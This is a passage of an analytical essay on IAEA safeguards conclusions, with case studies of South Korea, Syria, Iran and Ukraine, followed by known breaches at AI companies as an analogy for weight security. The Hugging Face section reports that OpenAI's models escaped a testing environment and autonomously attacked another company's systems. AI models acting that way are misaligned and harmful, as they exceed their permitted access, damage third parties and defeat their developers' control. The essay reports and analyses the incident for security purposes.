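The figures are only illustrative, and the steps may not be independent. A state that is good at hiding a workshop is probably also good at hiding a laboratory, which would make the real chance lower.

The agency has since standardised the analysis, as it reported in *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Experts from 13 countries, including Russia, helped it define a model of a secret facility with standard processing times, so that analysts working on different countries start from the same assumptions. The analysts estimate how long the state would need to complete each route. A route of two years or less counts as near term, and one of five years or more as long term. The agency sets higher detection goals for short routes and for those that involve the most sensitive material, and its analysts choose inspections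 and other checks to meet those goals.

### Clearing up what does not fit

The agency has a state evaluation group for every state with a safeguards agreement, led by an officer responsible for that country. The group looks for inconsistencies, such as a building that appears in a satellite image but not on the state's site map, or a published experiment that used material missing from the state's accounts. It rules out a mislabelled sample or a laboratory mistake, then asks the state to explain. If the explanation isn't good enough, inspectors may go and look.

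In South Korea the group's work took about four years. When the agency reported to the Board in November 2004, it was still asking for the operating records of the plutonium experiment, which South Korea said no longer existed. It also wanted to examine the dismantled conversion equipment, and it had not explained the depleted uranium in the samples from the mine.

The Board discussed the report on 26 November and, in its chair's conclusion (IAEA, 2004), called the failure to report the experiments "of serious concern". It also noted that the quantities were not significant, that there was no sign the experiments had continued, and that South Korea was co-operating. It did not refer the country to the Security Council (VOA, *IAEA Will Not Refer Seoul to UN Over Nuclear Experiments*, 2004).

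The agency announced in June 2008 that it had resolved its concerns. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA South Korean Concerns Resolved*, South Korea was then hoping for American support for a process that extracts plutonium and similar elements from spent fuel, and the two countries were about to start talks on a new nuclear agreement. The government would therefore benefit from a clean finding, though that alone is no reason to doubt it.

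### What the agency may write

After a group finishes its yearly evaluation, its report goes through several rounds of internal review. A committee then recommends a conclusion to the Director General, who reports the conclusions for all states to the Board. The full report is confidential, but once the Board has considered it, the agency publishes a summary called the Safeguards Statement.

The wording depends on the agreement. The table below gives the current wording, from the IAEA's website, and the number of states that received each version for 2024, from an IAEA summary.

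| Agreement in force | The IAEA found no indication of | What it concludes | States, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and protocol, evaluation complete | Diversion of declared material; undeclared production or processing at declared places; undeclared material or activities | "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" | 75 |
| Comprehensive agreement and protocol, evaluation continuing | Diversion of declared material; undeclared production or processing at declared places | "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" | 61 |
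| Comprehensive agreement only | Diversion of declared material; undeclared production or processing at declared places | "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" | 31 |
| Agreement on particular items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | Diversion or misuse of those items | The items "remained in peaceful activities" | 3 |
| Voluntary agreement (the five recognised nuclear-weapon states) | Undeclared withdrawal from safeguards | Material in selected facilities "remained in peaceful activities", or left safeguards as the agreement allows | 5 |

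Another 15 states had the old protocol for countries with very little nuclear material, and the agency drew no conclusion for them.

A state without an Additional Protocol can therefore receive the same sentence as a state that has one but is still waiting for the evaluation to finish. The agency still looks for undeclared material in states without the protocol. It evaluates what it knows about them, asks questions and can demand a special inspection. But it will not draw a conclusion from these methods because they are too weak.

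The IAEA offers credible rather than absolute assurance, and this depends heavily on judgement. In its 2014 document, the agency wrote that it must carry out a "sufficient level" of checks and find no indication that "in its judgement" would be a safeguards concern.

IAEA staff have to decide how much checking is enough, when an answer settles a question, and whether anything still unexplained is a concern. The agency can therefore draw the broader conclusion while an old question remains partly unanswered, provided its staff do not think it matters. For instance, South Korea could not produce the operating records of its plutonium experiment, so the agency had to satisfy itself by other means. To be absolutely sure, the agency would have to have looked everywhere and misread nothing.

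The agency can put numbers on only part of this. For declared material, it plans inspections around a detection probability, the chance that a check reveals a diversion if one has occurred. The traditional targets are 90%, 50% or 20%, depending on the type of material and the purpose of the inspection. For undeclared material in the rest of the country, the 2014 document says only that the agency would specify its level of effort "in more general terms". The more recent method sets targets for the hidden steps on each route, but these depend on assumptions about what a secret facility would look like. The detection probability for a routine inspection is better founded because the inspectors know how many items there are and how many they measured.

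### How long states wait

South Korea waited a little over four years after its protocol came into force to receive the broader conclusion, and Japan waited about as long. Japan's protocol came into force in December 1999, and it has held the conclusion every year since 2004, as its Permanent Mission in Vienna (2026) told the Board. Other states have waited much longer. Morocco brought its protocol into force in 2011 and first received the conclusion for 2024. The United Arab Emirates has had a protocol since 2010, and 2025 was the fourth year for which it received the conclusion, according to *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* (Rasheed, 2026). That puts its first at about 2022.

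According to the IAEA (2007), 32 of the 75 states with both agreements had the broader conclusion for 2006. For 2025, by the EU's figures, 75 of 138 had it. The number of states with the conclusion more than doubled, but their share rose only from 43% to 54%, partly because more states now have both agreements.

The published statement does not explain why a particular state is still waiting. The state's paperwork may be late, the agency may not have reached the case yet, or its analysts may have found something that worries them. If the experiments had not become public, an outsider in 2006 could not have known which of these applied to South Korea.

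### Fewer inspections afterwards

After a state receives the broader conclusion, the IAEA can inspect it less, under an arrangement called integrated safeguards. The agency first introduced this arrangement in Australia in 2001 and was applying it in 53 states by 2014. In South Korea it began on 1 July 2008, according to *Research on the IAEA State-Level Safeguards Approach in KAERI*, and covered all facilities from 2009, according to KINAC, the country's nuclear control institute.

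For example, if the agency does not know whether a state has a secret plant for separating plutonium, it has to check the state's spent reactor fuel often, because stolen fuel could become bomb material within months. If it has concluded that no such plant exists, it can check less often, because the state would have to build one first.

Some of the inspections that remain come at short notice or unannounced, so the operator can't prepare for them. At some plants the operator also files regular, time-stamped electronic statements of what it is doing, which it cannot take back. Inspectors later check a few at random. An operator who wants to cheat has to file a false statement before knowing whether inspectors will check it.

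The reduction carries a risk, because the agency looks less closely at what is declared on the basis of its judgement that nothing is hidden. If that judgement were wrong, inspectors would be visiting less often in the state where they were most needed. To guard against this, the agency repeats the evaluation each year, continues to look for undeclared activities, and can still use complementary access.

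By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied the newer path analysis to 45 states with the broader conclusion. The expected number of yearly field visits stayed the same or fell for almost all of them and rose slightly for a few.

### The dispute over judging a state as a whole

The agency calls this approach the state-level concept, because it looks at a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole instead of applying the same checklist at every plant. Some governments did not like it. In 2012 the General Conference asked for an explanation, and several Board members had more questions when they discussed the agency's report in September 2013. The staff held six technical meetings with member states in the first seven months of 2014 and then produced the longer document.

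The critics worried about discrimination. Under a uniform checklist, two states with identical reactors would get the same inspections. Analysts judging each country as a whole might treat one state more harshly because they, or powerful member states, distrust its government. The critics also worried that a hostile state could feed the agency false or selective intelligence, and that the accused state might never see the original evidence.

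In the 2014 document the staff replied that path analysis concerns what a state could do technically and involves no judgement about what it intends. They listed six factors that can affect how they treat a state, and said that there were no others:

- the type of agreement in force and the conclusion the agency has drawn;
- the state's fuel cycle and technical capabilities;
- the competence of its own nuclear accounting authority;
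- the agency's ability to use particular measures there;
- the state's co-operation with the agency;
- the agency's past experience in the state.

They also said that the concept gives the agency no new rights and adds no obligations for states. They answered that they check all intelligence and take it first to the state concerned, and that some of it has proved not to be credible. In 2025 the agency said it aimed to be able to "differentiate between States without discrimination".

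The reply on path analysis is fairly convincing. A state with an enrichment plant could make a bomb faster than a state with a single research reactor, and under the 1971 model agreement the agency was already supposed to concentrate on the sensitive stages of the fuel cycle. The reply is weaker on the last two factors. How co-operative a state has been is partly a matter of opinion, and a government that gets on badly with the agency may look unco-operative for reasons unrelated to hidden uranium. The internal reviews and standard methods limit bias, but the evaluations are confidential, so outsiders have to take this largely on trust.

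Critics of the IAEA's use of foreign intelligence have a real complaint but no good alternative. Photographs from other governments led inspectors to Iraq's calutrons and to the suspected waste stores in North Korea. Without such help, the agency would lose one of its few ways of finding sites it doesn't know about. The more serious problem may be that the help is uneven. Governments with good satellites mostly watch their rivals, so the agency is less likely to get a tip about a friend of the major powers. In South Korea, an American ally, the known evidence came from the state, the inspectors and published sources.

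Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) compared South Korea with Iran because the agency reported on both in the same week of November 2004. It argued that South Korea had done everything Iran had done up to 2003, and had enriched uranium to a higher level, but escaped without "even a slap on the wrist", while Iran faced an open-ended investigation.

The article is partly wrong. It counts at least ten secret enrichment experiments from 1993 onwards, but the IAEA counted at least ten experiments connected with the laser work, and most of those were preparatory tests of how uranium evaporates or absorbs light. Only the experiments in 2000 separated isotopes. The Board also did rebuke South Korea, though mildly. But the article is right that the agency's list of South Korean failures is serious. The list includes unreported enrichment, unreported plutonium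 separation and a false entry in the accounts, spread over nearly two decades. The Board never formally found the country in non-compliance.

The small quantities, the end of the experiments and South Korea's co-operation may justify that leniency. Either way, the Board, which consists of governments, made the choice, and the analysts kept asking questions for more than three years afterwards. So the case is better evidence that politics affects what happens after a violation than that it affects how the staff evaluate a state.

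### Has the conclusion ever been wrong?

No state is publicly known to have held the broader conclusion while hiding a weapons programme or significant undeclared material. The Board has found six states in non-compliance with their safeguards agreements (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria), and none of them held the conclusion at the time. Some states have lost it, including Ukraine, where the war prevents inspectors from verifying some of the declared material, but this loss of access does not show that the earlier conclusion was wrong.

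South Korea and Libya are the closest cases to a test of the method, but in both the secret work came to light before the agency granted the conclusion. Libya gave up a secret weapons programme in 2003 and received the conclusion later. In South Korea, the agency had detected the plutonium experiment from wipe samples and was asking about the laser laboratory before it granted the conclusion. That is a point in the method's favour, though the first evidence of the plutonium took more than 15 years to appear, and an admission took more than six years after that. If South Korea's additional protocol had come into force in 1995, the agency might have finished its evaluation before it took the samples that revealed the experiment.

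If the number of states receiving the broader conclusion rose steadily from 32 for 2006 to 75 for 2024, the IAEA drew it about a thousand times in those years without a known error. But many of those states were never likely to cheat. States under integrated safeguards in 2014 included the Holy See, Monaco and Palau, and the agency would have been right about them every year without any checking. Most of the real evidence of how reliable the conclusion is comes from a handful of states with large nuclear industries and possible motives to cheat, such as Japan and South Korea.

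An error might also have gone undetected. The main way to discover that an earlier conclusion was false is the agency's own yearly evaluation, which uses much the same sources and methods as the evaluation that produced the mistake. Otherwise, a defector, another country's intelligence service or a confession like South Africa's would have to reveal it.

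## Syria, Iran and Ukraine: when the IAEA cannot give the assurance

The IAEA has to draw the broader conclusion again each year, and it can't do so for a country where inspectors are unable to see what they need to, even if the government has done nothing wrong. Ukraine had the conclusion and lost it because of a war. Syria and Iran never had it, and in both countries the agency spent many years asking about places and material it could not examine.

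### Syria: nineteen years from the bombing to an answer

Syria had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol, and it had declared very little. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, that Israel said was a nearly finished secret nuclear reactor. The IAEA closed its questions about the building in September 2026. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) and *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026) describe most of these events.

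| Date | Event | Where the evidence came from |
|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | Israel bombs the building | Israeli intelligence |
| 2008 | The IAEA opens an investigation | Information the agency received about the site |
| June 2011 | The IAEA has judged the building "very likely" a reactor, and its Board finds Syria in non-compliance | The agency's own evaluation, with little help from Syria |
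| 2024 | Inspectors take samples at three related places and find processed uranium at one | The agency's samples, which the old government allowed |
| June 2025 | Syria's new government promises unrestricted access | – |
| July 2026 | Syria reports a store of nuclear material | The new government |
| August–September 2026 | The IAEA confirms about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal | Inspections, with the new government's help |

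IAEA inspectors did not find the reactor at Dair Alzour. The agency's routine work in Syria covered only declared material, which in 2019, for example, was at a miniature research reactor near Damascus and one other location in the city. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe* (2026) recalls that the public learned of Dair Alzour only after the air strike. Murphy (2026), in *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*, reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, called the reactor "almost completed" and said its type was very efficient at making material for weapons. He would not judge what the government of Bashar al-Assad had intended. If Israel had not found the building, Syria might well have started making plutonium before the IAEA asked any questions.

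An Additional Protocol would probably not have changed that. Syria would have had to report its whole fuel cycle, but a government that hid a reactor would presumably have left the fuel plant out of that report too. The protocol would have been more useful after 2008, when the agency knew roughly where to look, because inspectors could have asked to take samples at other places they named.

The agency's 2011 judgement was right, and the agency reached it even though the Assad government had levelled the site, denied any undeclared nuclear work and obstructed the investigation. When inspectors began excavating the site under the new government, Grossi said the results confirmed what the agency had long believed.

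The agency was right about the reactor but still did not know where the fuel was. Its best clue came from the 2024 samples. Shetty (2025) reports in *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* that one of the three places yielded many particles of processed natural uranium, some of them consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate into oxide. That conversion is an early step in making fuel, so the particles showed that somebody had worked with uranium there, but not how much or where it had gone. The metal itself came to light only when Syria wrote to the agency on 17 July 2026 to say that it had discovered nuclear material.

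About 55 of the 73 tonnes were fuel rods. The IAEA treats 10 tonnes of natural uranium as the amount from which a bomb might be made, so by that measure the store held enough for seven. But Syria would still have had to enrich the uranium or turn it into plutonium, and Israel had destroyed the reactor.

Outside information had led the agency to the site, but it was less reliable about the material stored there. On 10 August the news site Axios cited American officials as saying the material was yellowcake, a refined ore. Three weeks later the IAEA reported that it was metal, most of it already made into rods. Yellowcake is a raw material with many possible uses, while rods of natural uranium metal suit only a few types of reactor, including the type that is good for making plutonium.

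The final stage depended almost entirely on a change of government. Assad fell in December 2024, and Grossi agreed on access with the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, in Damascus the following June. Kroepke (2025) notes in *IAEA Gains Access to Former Syrian Nuclear Sites* that the deal covered four locations. Opening them was easy for the new government, which could blame its predecessor for everything they contained and stood to end Syria's non-compliance. The Assad government would have had to admit building the reactor after denying it for years, so the agency's questions would probably still be open if it had survived.

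Inspectors have seen the 73 tonnes Syria showed them, but they can't be sure there was no more. In South Africa, the agency compared the uranium that went into a plant with the uranium that came out. For Syria, it would need to know how much uranium the Assad government obtained. Sonia Farrey, the British representative, told the Board her government was still looking forward to updates on the origin of the material (Farrey (2026), in *Syria*).

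*IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the Board nevertheless ended the finding of non-compliance by consensus on 9 September 2026. By then Syria had given the agency accounting reports and design information for the reactor, the fuel plant and the store. The excavation was still going on, and the Board asked Grossi to keep reporting on it. The decision did not give Syria the broader conclusion, because Syria still has no Additional Protocol. Farrey urged it to adopt one.

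Meanwhile, Syria continued to receive the narrower conclusion. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) repeats that Syria had very likely built a reactor without declaring it, and that Syria had not answered the agency's latest calls for cooperation. It also concludes that Syria's declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. Both statements were true, because the conclusion covered only the material Syria had declared, which did not include the uranium for the reactor. A reader unfamiliar with how the agency words its conclusions could easily have taken this one as good news about the country.

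### Iran: a finding with sanctions attached

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily until February 2006, but never brought it into force. It applied the protocol again under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, a July 2015 agreement in which it accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. The other participants were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union.

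The UN Security Council endorsed the agreement in resolution 2231, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints. Under the resolution, the earlier UN sanctions would end once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had carried out a list of initial steps, leaving a shorter set of restrictions in place. The resolution also asked the Director General to report as soon as the agency reached the broader conclusion for Iran.

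The second report could end many of the remaining restrictions early. An annex to the resolution gave those restrictions two possible end dates, a fixed one and the day on which the agency reported the broader conclusion, and the earlier of the two applied. The clock for the fixed dates started on 18 October 2015:

| Restrictions | Fixed end date | Could the broader conclusion end them sooner? |
|---|---|---|
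| Arms sales | October 2020 | Yes |
| Missile technology and asset freezes | October 2023 | Yes |
| Controls on nuclear-related purchases | October 2025 | No |

A judgement by IAEA analysts could therefore have reopened Iran's trade in arms or missile parts. This gave Iran a reason to be more open with inspectors than the agreement required. It also gave other governments a reason to press the agency, either to finish quickly or to keep raising questions. Because its evaluations are confidential, the agency would have had trouble showing that such pressure had not influenced it.

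The fixed dates relieved most of the pressure on the agency, because its staff could evaluate for as long as they liked without keeping Iran under those restrictions indefinitely. But the dates also meant that the restrictions could end whether or not the agency had received any reassurance. The limits on arms expired in 2020 and those on missiles in 2023, and the agency had not drawn the conclusion for Iran by either date. When the missile limits expired, Iran had not applied the protocol for more than two and a half years.

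The early route was never very promising, because Japan and South Korea had each waited more than four years for the conclusion and both had less to explain than Iran. The Security Council stated that the agreement's provisions should not set a precedent for any other state, so the link between sanctions and the conclusion applied only to Iran.

The resolution also allowed a dispute over compliance to bring back sanctions. If a party to the agreement complained of serious non-performance, the old sanctions returned unless the Council voted within 30 days to continue the relief. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to end the relief but not to stop the sanctions returning. France, Germany and the United Kingdom made such a complaint in August 2025. Iran, Russia and China dispute that it was valid, but the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026)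 records that the Board treats the old resolutions as applying again from 28 September 2025, three weeks before resolution 2231 would have expired.

### Iran since 2021: losing the two conclusions in turn

Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, nearly three years after the United States left the agreement and reimposed sanctions. Since then Iran has sent no updated declarations and allowed no complementary access. The IAEA's report to its Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (GOV/2026/33, 4 June 2026), says the agency cannot give "credible assurance about the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities" until Iran applies the protocol again.

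The agency also lost access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, the spinning machines Iran uses to enrich uranium. A secret enrichment plant needs centrifuges, so knowing how many Iran has made would help the agency judge whether some have gone missing. Iran also stopped sending early designs for new plants, which the Board had asked states to provide since 1992.

For another four years, inspectors visited Iran's declared enrichment plants and measured what they produced. The agency could therefore still say a good deal about declared material, though little about the rest of the country.

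On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared material, and the same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn its inspectors. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. In September it agreed with Grossi on how inspections could resume, but it cancelled the agreement on 20 November. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026.

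The agency had estimated that Iran had just under ten tonnes of enriched uranium as of 13 June 2025. The most worrying part was 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%, which contains up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms per bomb, which gives the ten bombs that officials often mention. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of the 440.9, and the rest was an estimate.

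News reports still quote the 440.9 kilograms, sometimes as Iran's current stock, but the agency uses the figure only for June 2025. GOV/2026/33 says that the agency cannot give any information on the stock's present size, composition or whereabouts. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) says that inspectors should normally check such material every month.

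### Why a gap is hard to close

The agency says it has lost "continuity of knowledge" over this uranium. After inspectors measure a container, they can seal it or point a camera at it, and the measurement remains valid as long as the seal or footage is intact. Otherwise, they know only what was there on the day they measured it.

Inspectors could restore much of this knowledge by going back and measuring everything again. Bombing makes that harder, because some of the uranium may be under rubble or scattered. If inspectors eventually found 400 of the 440.9 kilograms, the agency would have to decide whether the missing 40 or so, nearly enough for one bomb, had been lost in the attacks or taken away. An AI company with a gap in its logs could not learn even that much about whether its weights had been stolen by checking its files, because copying leaves the original in place.

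Satellite images can't fill such a gap either. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the highly enriched uranium, but they could not show what the vehicles were carrying. The agency has had the same difficulty in North Korea, where no inspector has worked since April 2009. In its report for 2019, it described signs at Yongbyon consistent with the use of an enrichment plant, but said that without access it could not confirm what was happening in any of the buildings. It drew no conclusion for North Korea.

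The IAEA also could not draw part of the narrower conclusion for Iran. In January 2026 it warned that without reports and access it would be unable to conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material. According to the EU, the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about the material previously declared at several Iranian facilities.

The latest reports describe no improvement in access to the bombed sites. On 10 June 2026 the Board ordered Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it (Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026)). In a confidential report on 13 November, the agency said it was increasingly concerned about the new plant at Isfahan and did not know its exact location or status, or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its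 report says* (2026). In September inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station, which runs on low-enriched fuel from Russia.

Iran says it can't discuss inspections while the American president is publicly threatening to attack its nuclear sites. It also complained that the United States had offered up to $20 million for information about its programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learns confidential. The agency says the safeguards agreement remains in force and Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances.

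Iran has some reason to worry that an inspection report locating its surviving uranium would help anyone planning another raid. But that concern does not cover everything Iran has closed. The agency lists 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities as unaffected by the attacks of June 2025. Three of those are the units at Bushehr. In the months before GOV/2026/33, inspectors did not get into any of the other ten, which include several small research reactors and a waste store.

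### Ukraine and Libya

In 2019 the agency drew the broader conclusion for Ukraine and was inspecting the country less often as a result. For 2025 it again could not draw the conclusion, because conditions outside Ukraine's control prevented inspectors from verifying some of the material Ukraine had declared. According to the EU's statement to the Board, the agency found nothing to suggest a proliferation concern, and its inspectors' work in Ukraine still allowed it to draw a safeguards conclusion for the year.

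Ukraine had reported the material, cooperated with the agency and brought its protocol into force. But the agency can't vouch for all the material in a country if inspectors can't reach some of it, and its standard for the conclusion makes no exception for states that are not to blame.

Another state lost the conclusion for 2019. In its summary for that year, the agency reported the change without naming the state or giving a reason. Libya appears later in the report among the states that received the narrower conclusion, and Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, identified it as the state in a margin note on a copy that is now public. Libya was in a civil war in 2019, so inspectors may have been unable to work there safely, but that is a guess.

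The sentence that covered Libya for 2019 also covered 61 other states, including Iran, which had several enrichment plants, and Vanuatu, which has no nuclear industry. The wording therefore does not signal suspicion. When the agency suspects something, its Director General reports it to the Board separately, as he did with Syria.

### How much to read into a missing conclusion

Other governments still have to decide what to make of a state for which the agency cannot give the assurance. That depends on why inspectors lost access, and a rule from probability theory makes the reasoning explicit. Let *a* be the chance that a state with something to hide would end up closed to inspectors, and *b* the chance that an innocent state would. Then

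odds of a hidden programme, given the lost access = odds beforehand × *a* / *b*

Suppose an observer starts with a 5% suspicion of some state. If the state refuses access in peacetime, the observer might put *a* at 90% and *b* at 30%, which triples the odds and raises the suspicion to about 14%. If another country's invasion has cut the inspectors off, the invading army blocks access whether or not the state is hiding anything. *a* and *b* are then about equal, and the suspicion stays at 5%. These figures are invented, but they show why the same missing conclusion should count against one state and not another.

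Ukraine's situation is close to the invasion case. The observer has no new reason to suspect Ukraine, but lacks the reassurance that a year of clean inspections would have given.

Iran's refusals since June 2025 fall somewhere in between. Even a government with nothing to hide might keep inspectors away from sites that two foreign air forces had bombed and might bomb again. If *b* rises to 80% for that reason, the 5% suspicion grows only to about 5.6%. On this reading, the refusals are weak evidence of a secret programme, though they leave a great deal of uranium unaccounted for.

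The older evidence against Iran is stronger because it dates from before the attacks. In its resolution of 12 June 2025, the Board listed Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad as places where Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and related work. The agency had concluded that all three belonged to an organised secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that Iran kept leftover nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, then moved it elsewhere. Inspectors had found uranium particles at several undeclared places, and the Board said that Iran had cleaned up sites and offered no technically credible explanation.

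The particles show that there was uranium at these places, but not where it is now. The agency says it cannot tell whether Iran used up the material, mixed it with declared material or still has it outside safeguards. Iran maintains that it has declared everything. It did not discuss these questions with the agency in the three months before GOV/2026/33. The programme they concern had ended more than twenty years earlier.

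## Known breaches of AI companies: how they came to light

The IAEA learned how states hide nuclear material when some were caught doing it. Anyone trying to certify that a company's model weights were safe would have much less evidence, because the public knows of only a few breaches at AI companies, and few of those involved weights. The table lists four breaches.

| Company | What the intruder or insider got | Who noticed | When the public learned |
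|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Thousands of pages of trade secrets on AI chips and supercomputers | Google, about 19 months after the first upload | March 2024 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Details of its technology, from a staff forum | OpenAI | July 2024 |
| Meta, 2023 | The weights of LLaMA, a language model | Readers of the web forum where the leaker posted them | Within days |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Access to its systems | Hugging Face | July 2026 |

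A breach that nobody noticed, or that a company noticed and kept to itself, can't appear in a list like this.

### OpenAI: a hacker in the staff forum

In 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work. According to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024), the hacker took details about the design of the company's technology from the posts but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They did not tell the police either, because they believed the hacker had no link to a foreign government.

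*The New York Times* reported OpenAI's 2023 breach on 4 July 2024, about fifteen months after the company's staff learned of it. Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* notes that the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the incident. OpenAI had not reported the breach publicly before then, according to Fortune (2024), so it might still be secret if those two people had not spoken to the newspaper.

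OpenAI's executives may have been right that the hacker acted alone and got no further than the forum. But they reached that view without involving the police, who could have tested it, and outsiders could not check it because they did not know about the breach. The law now partly determines whether a company may keep such a breach secret.

### Google: an engineer with a right to read the files

Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, took thousands of pages of confidential information, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents concerned AI chip technology, and prosecutors said he wanted them for a startup in China (Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026)).

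According to the 2024 indictment, Ding copied text from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He did this from May 2022 until the spring of 2023, and copying the text into notes first helped him avoid detection at the time. In December 2023 Google detected another upload, which he had made while in China. Ding told an investigator that he only wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Later that month Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads.

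Google's monitoring caught Ding once, but the company accepted his explanation. It looked further back only after hearing about the startup, and could do so only because its records went back at least 19 months. Ding also had permission to read much of what he copied, so he did not have to break in.

A jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge later set aside the espionage counts but let the others stand, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Because the espionage counts were set aside, January headlines that call Ding a convicted spy are out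 of date. Economic espionage requires an intent to benefit a foreign government, so the remaining convictions establish that he stole the documents but not that he did it for China's government.

Ding's method would not have worked for weights. Several thousand pages of plain text take up roughly ten megabytes, and a one-terabyte weights file is about 100,000 times larger.

### Weights: leaks, but no confirmed break-in

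In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them. In 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Its examples were LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral, which surfaced in January 2024 and which outsiders recognised from its answers.

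Both leaks fit the definition of weight theft, because copies left their owners' control without permission. But nobody had to break into Meta or Mistral, since each company had already given its weights to outsiders. The LLaMA leak was also easy to notice because the leaker published the files, which a thief seeking an advantage over competitors would not do.

As of early December 2026, no company or government appears to have publicly confirmed that anyone broke into an AI company and stole the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Such a theft could have happened without being disclosed. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

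### Hugging Face: an intruder that was not a person

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried out the attack. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the models had escaped a testing environment and that OpenAI was still investigating on 22 July.

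Of the four cases, this one had the shortest delay between the victim's discovery and the public naming of a source. Both companies had reasons to disclose what happened. Hugging Face hosts other people's models and needs its users' trust, and OpenAI would have looked much worse if someone else had traced the attack back to it. A thief has reason to stay silent, so a theft of weights would probably not come to light this way.

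The case also adds a company's own models to the possible sources of theft. RAND's list of ways to steal weights, drawn up two years earlier, covers hackers, spies, suppliers and employees, but not models breaking out of a test. A company certifying that nobody has taken its weights would now have to account for what its models could reach, as well as what its staff could.

### How long intruders stay hidden

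Four cases are too few to show how quickly companies notice intruders, but security firms publish figures for companies in general. Some of the best recent figures are in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers break-ins that the Google-owned firm investigated in 2025. The median time from break-in to detection was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a back door that attackers plant on network equipment, lasted an average of 393 days.

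The company noticed the intrusion first in 52% of investigations, an outside party gave the first warning in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in 14%. Attackers mostly announce themselves to demand a ransom, and someone who wants to use stolen weights quietly has no reason to. If those cases are excluded, companies found about 60% of the intrusions themselves and learned of the rest from outsiders.

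All these figures count only intrusions that somebody found. If companies eventually discover 60% of all intrusions, the half of those found within 14 days make up only 30% of the total, and 40% are never found. Nobody knows the true share that companies discover, so nobody can correct the published median. The figures also leave out discoveries still to come, since an intrusion that began in 2025 and is found in 2028 will appear in the 2028 figures. And they cover only companies that hired Mandiant, usually because they already suspected something.

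The espionage figure is a better guide to weight theft than the overall median because spies, like weight thieves, benefit from staying unnoticed, but the figure covers only spies who were caught.

Companies that discover an intruder late also lose evidence. According to Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, companies commonly keep their logs for 90 days, so they cannot tell how a long-term intruder got in. If an intruder has been inside for 393 days, 90 days of logs cover less than a quarter of that time, and the company may be unable to say whether the intruder copied the weights in the first ten months. Kutscher adds that long-term intruders favour routers and similar devices that cannot run the usual detection software, and Mandiant found that some also delete logs.

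### Thirty-eight ways to steal weights

RAND's researchers took a different approach. For their 2024 report they interviewed 32 experts and listed ways in which someone could steal weights, looking for evidence that each had worked in a real attack. They arrived at 38 routes in nine groups:

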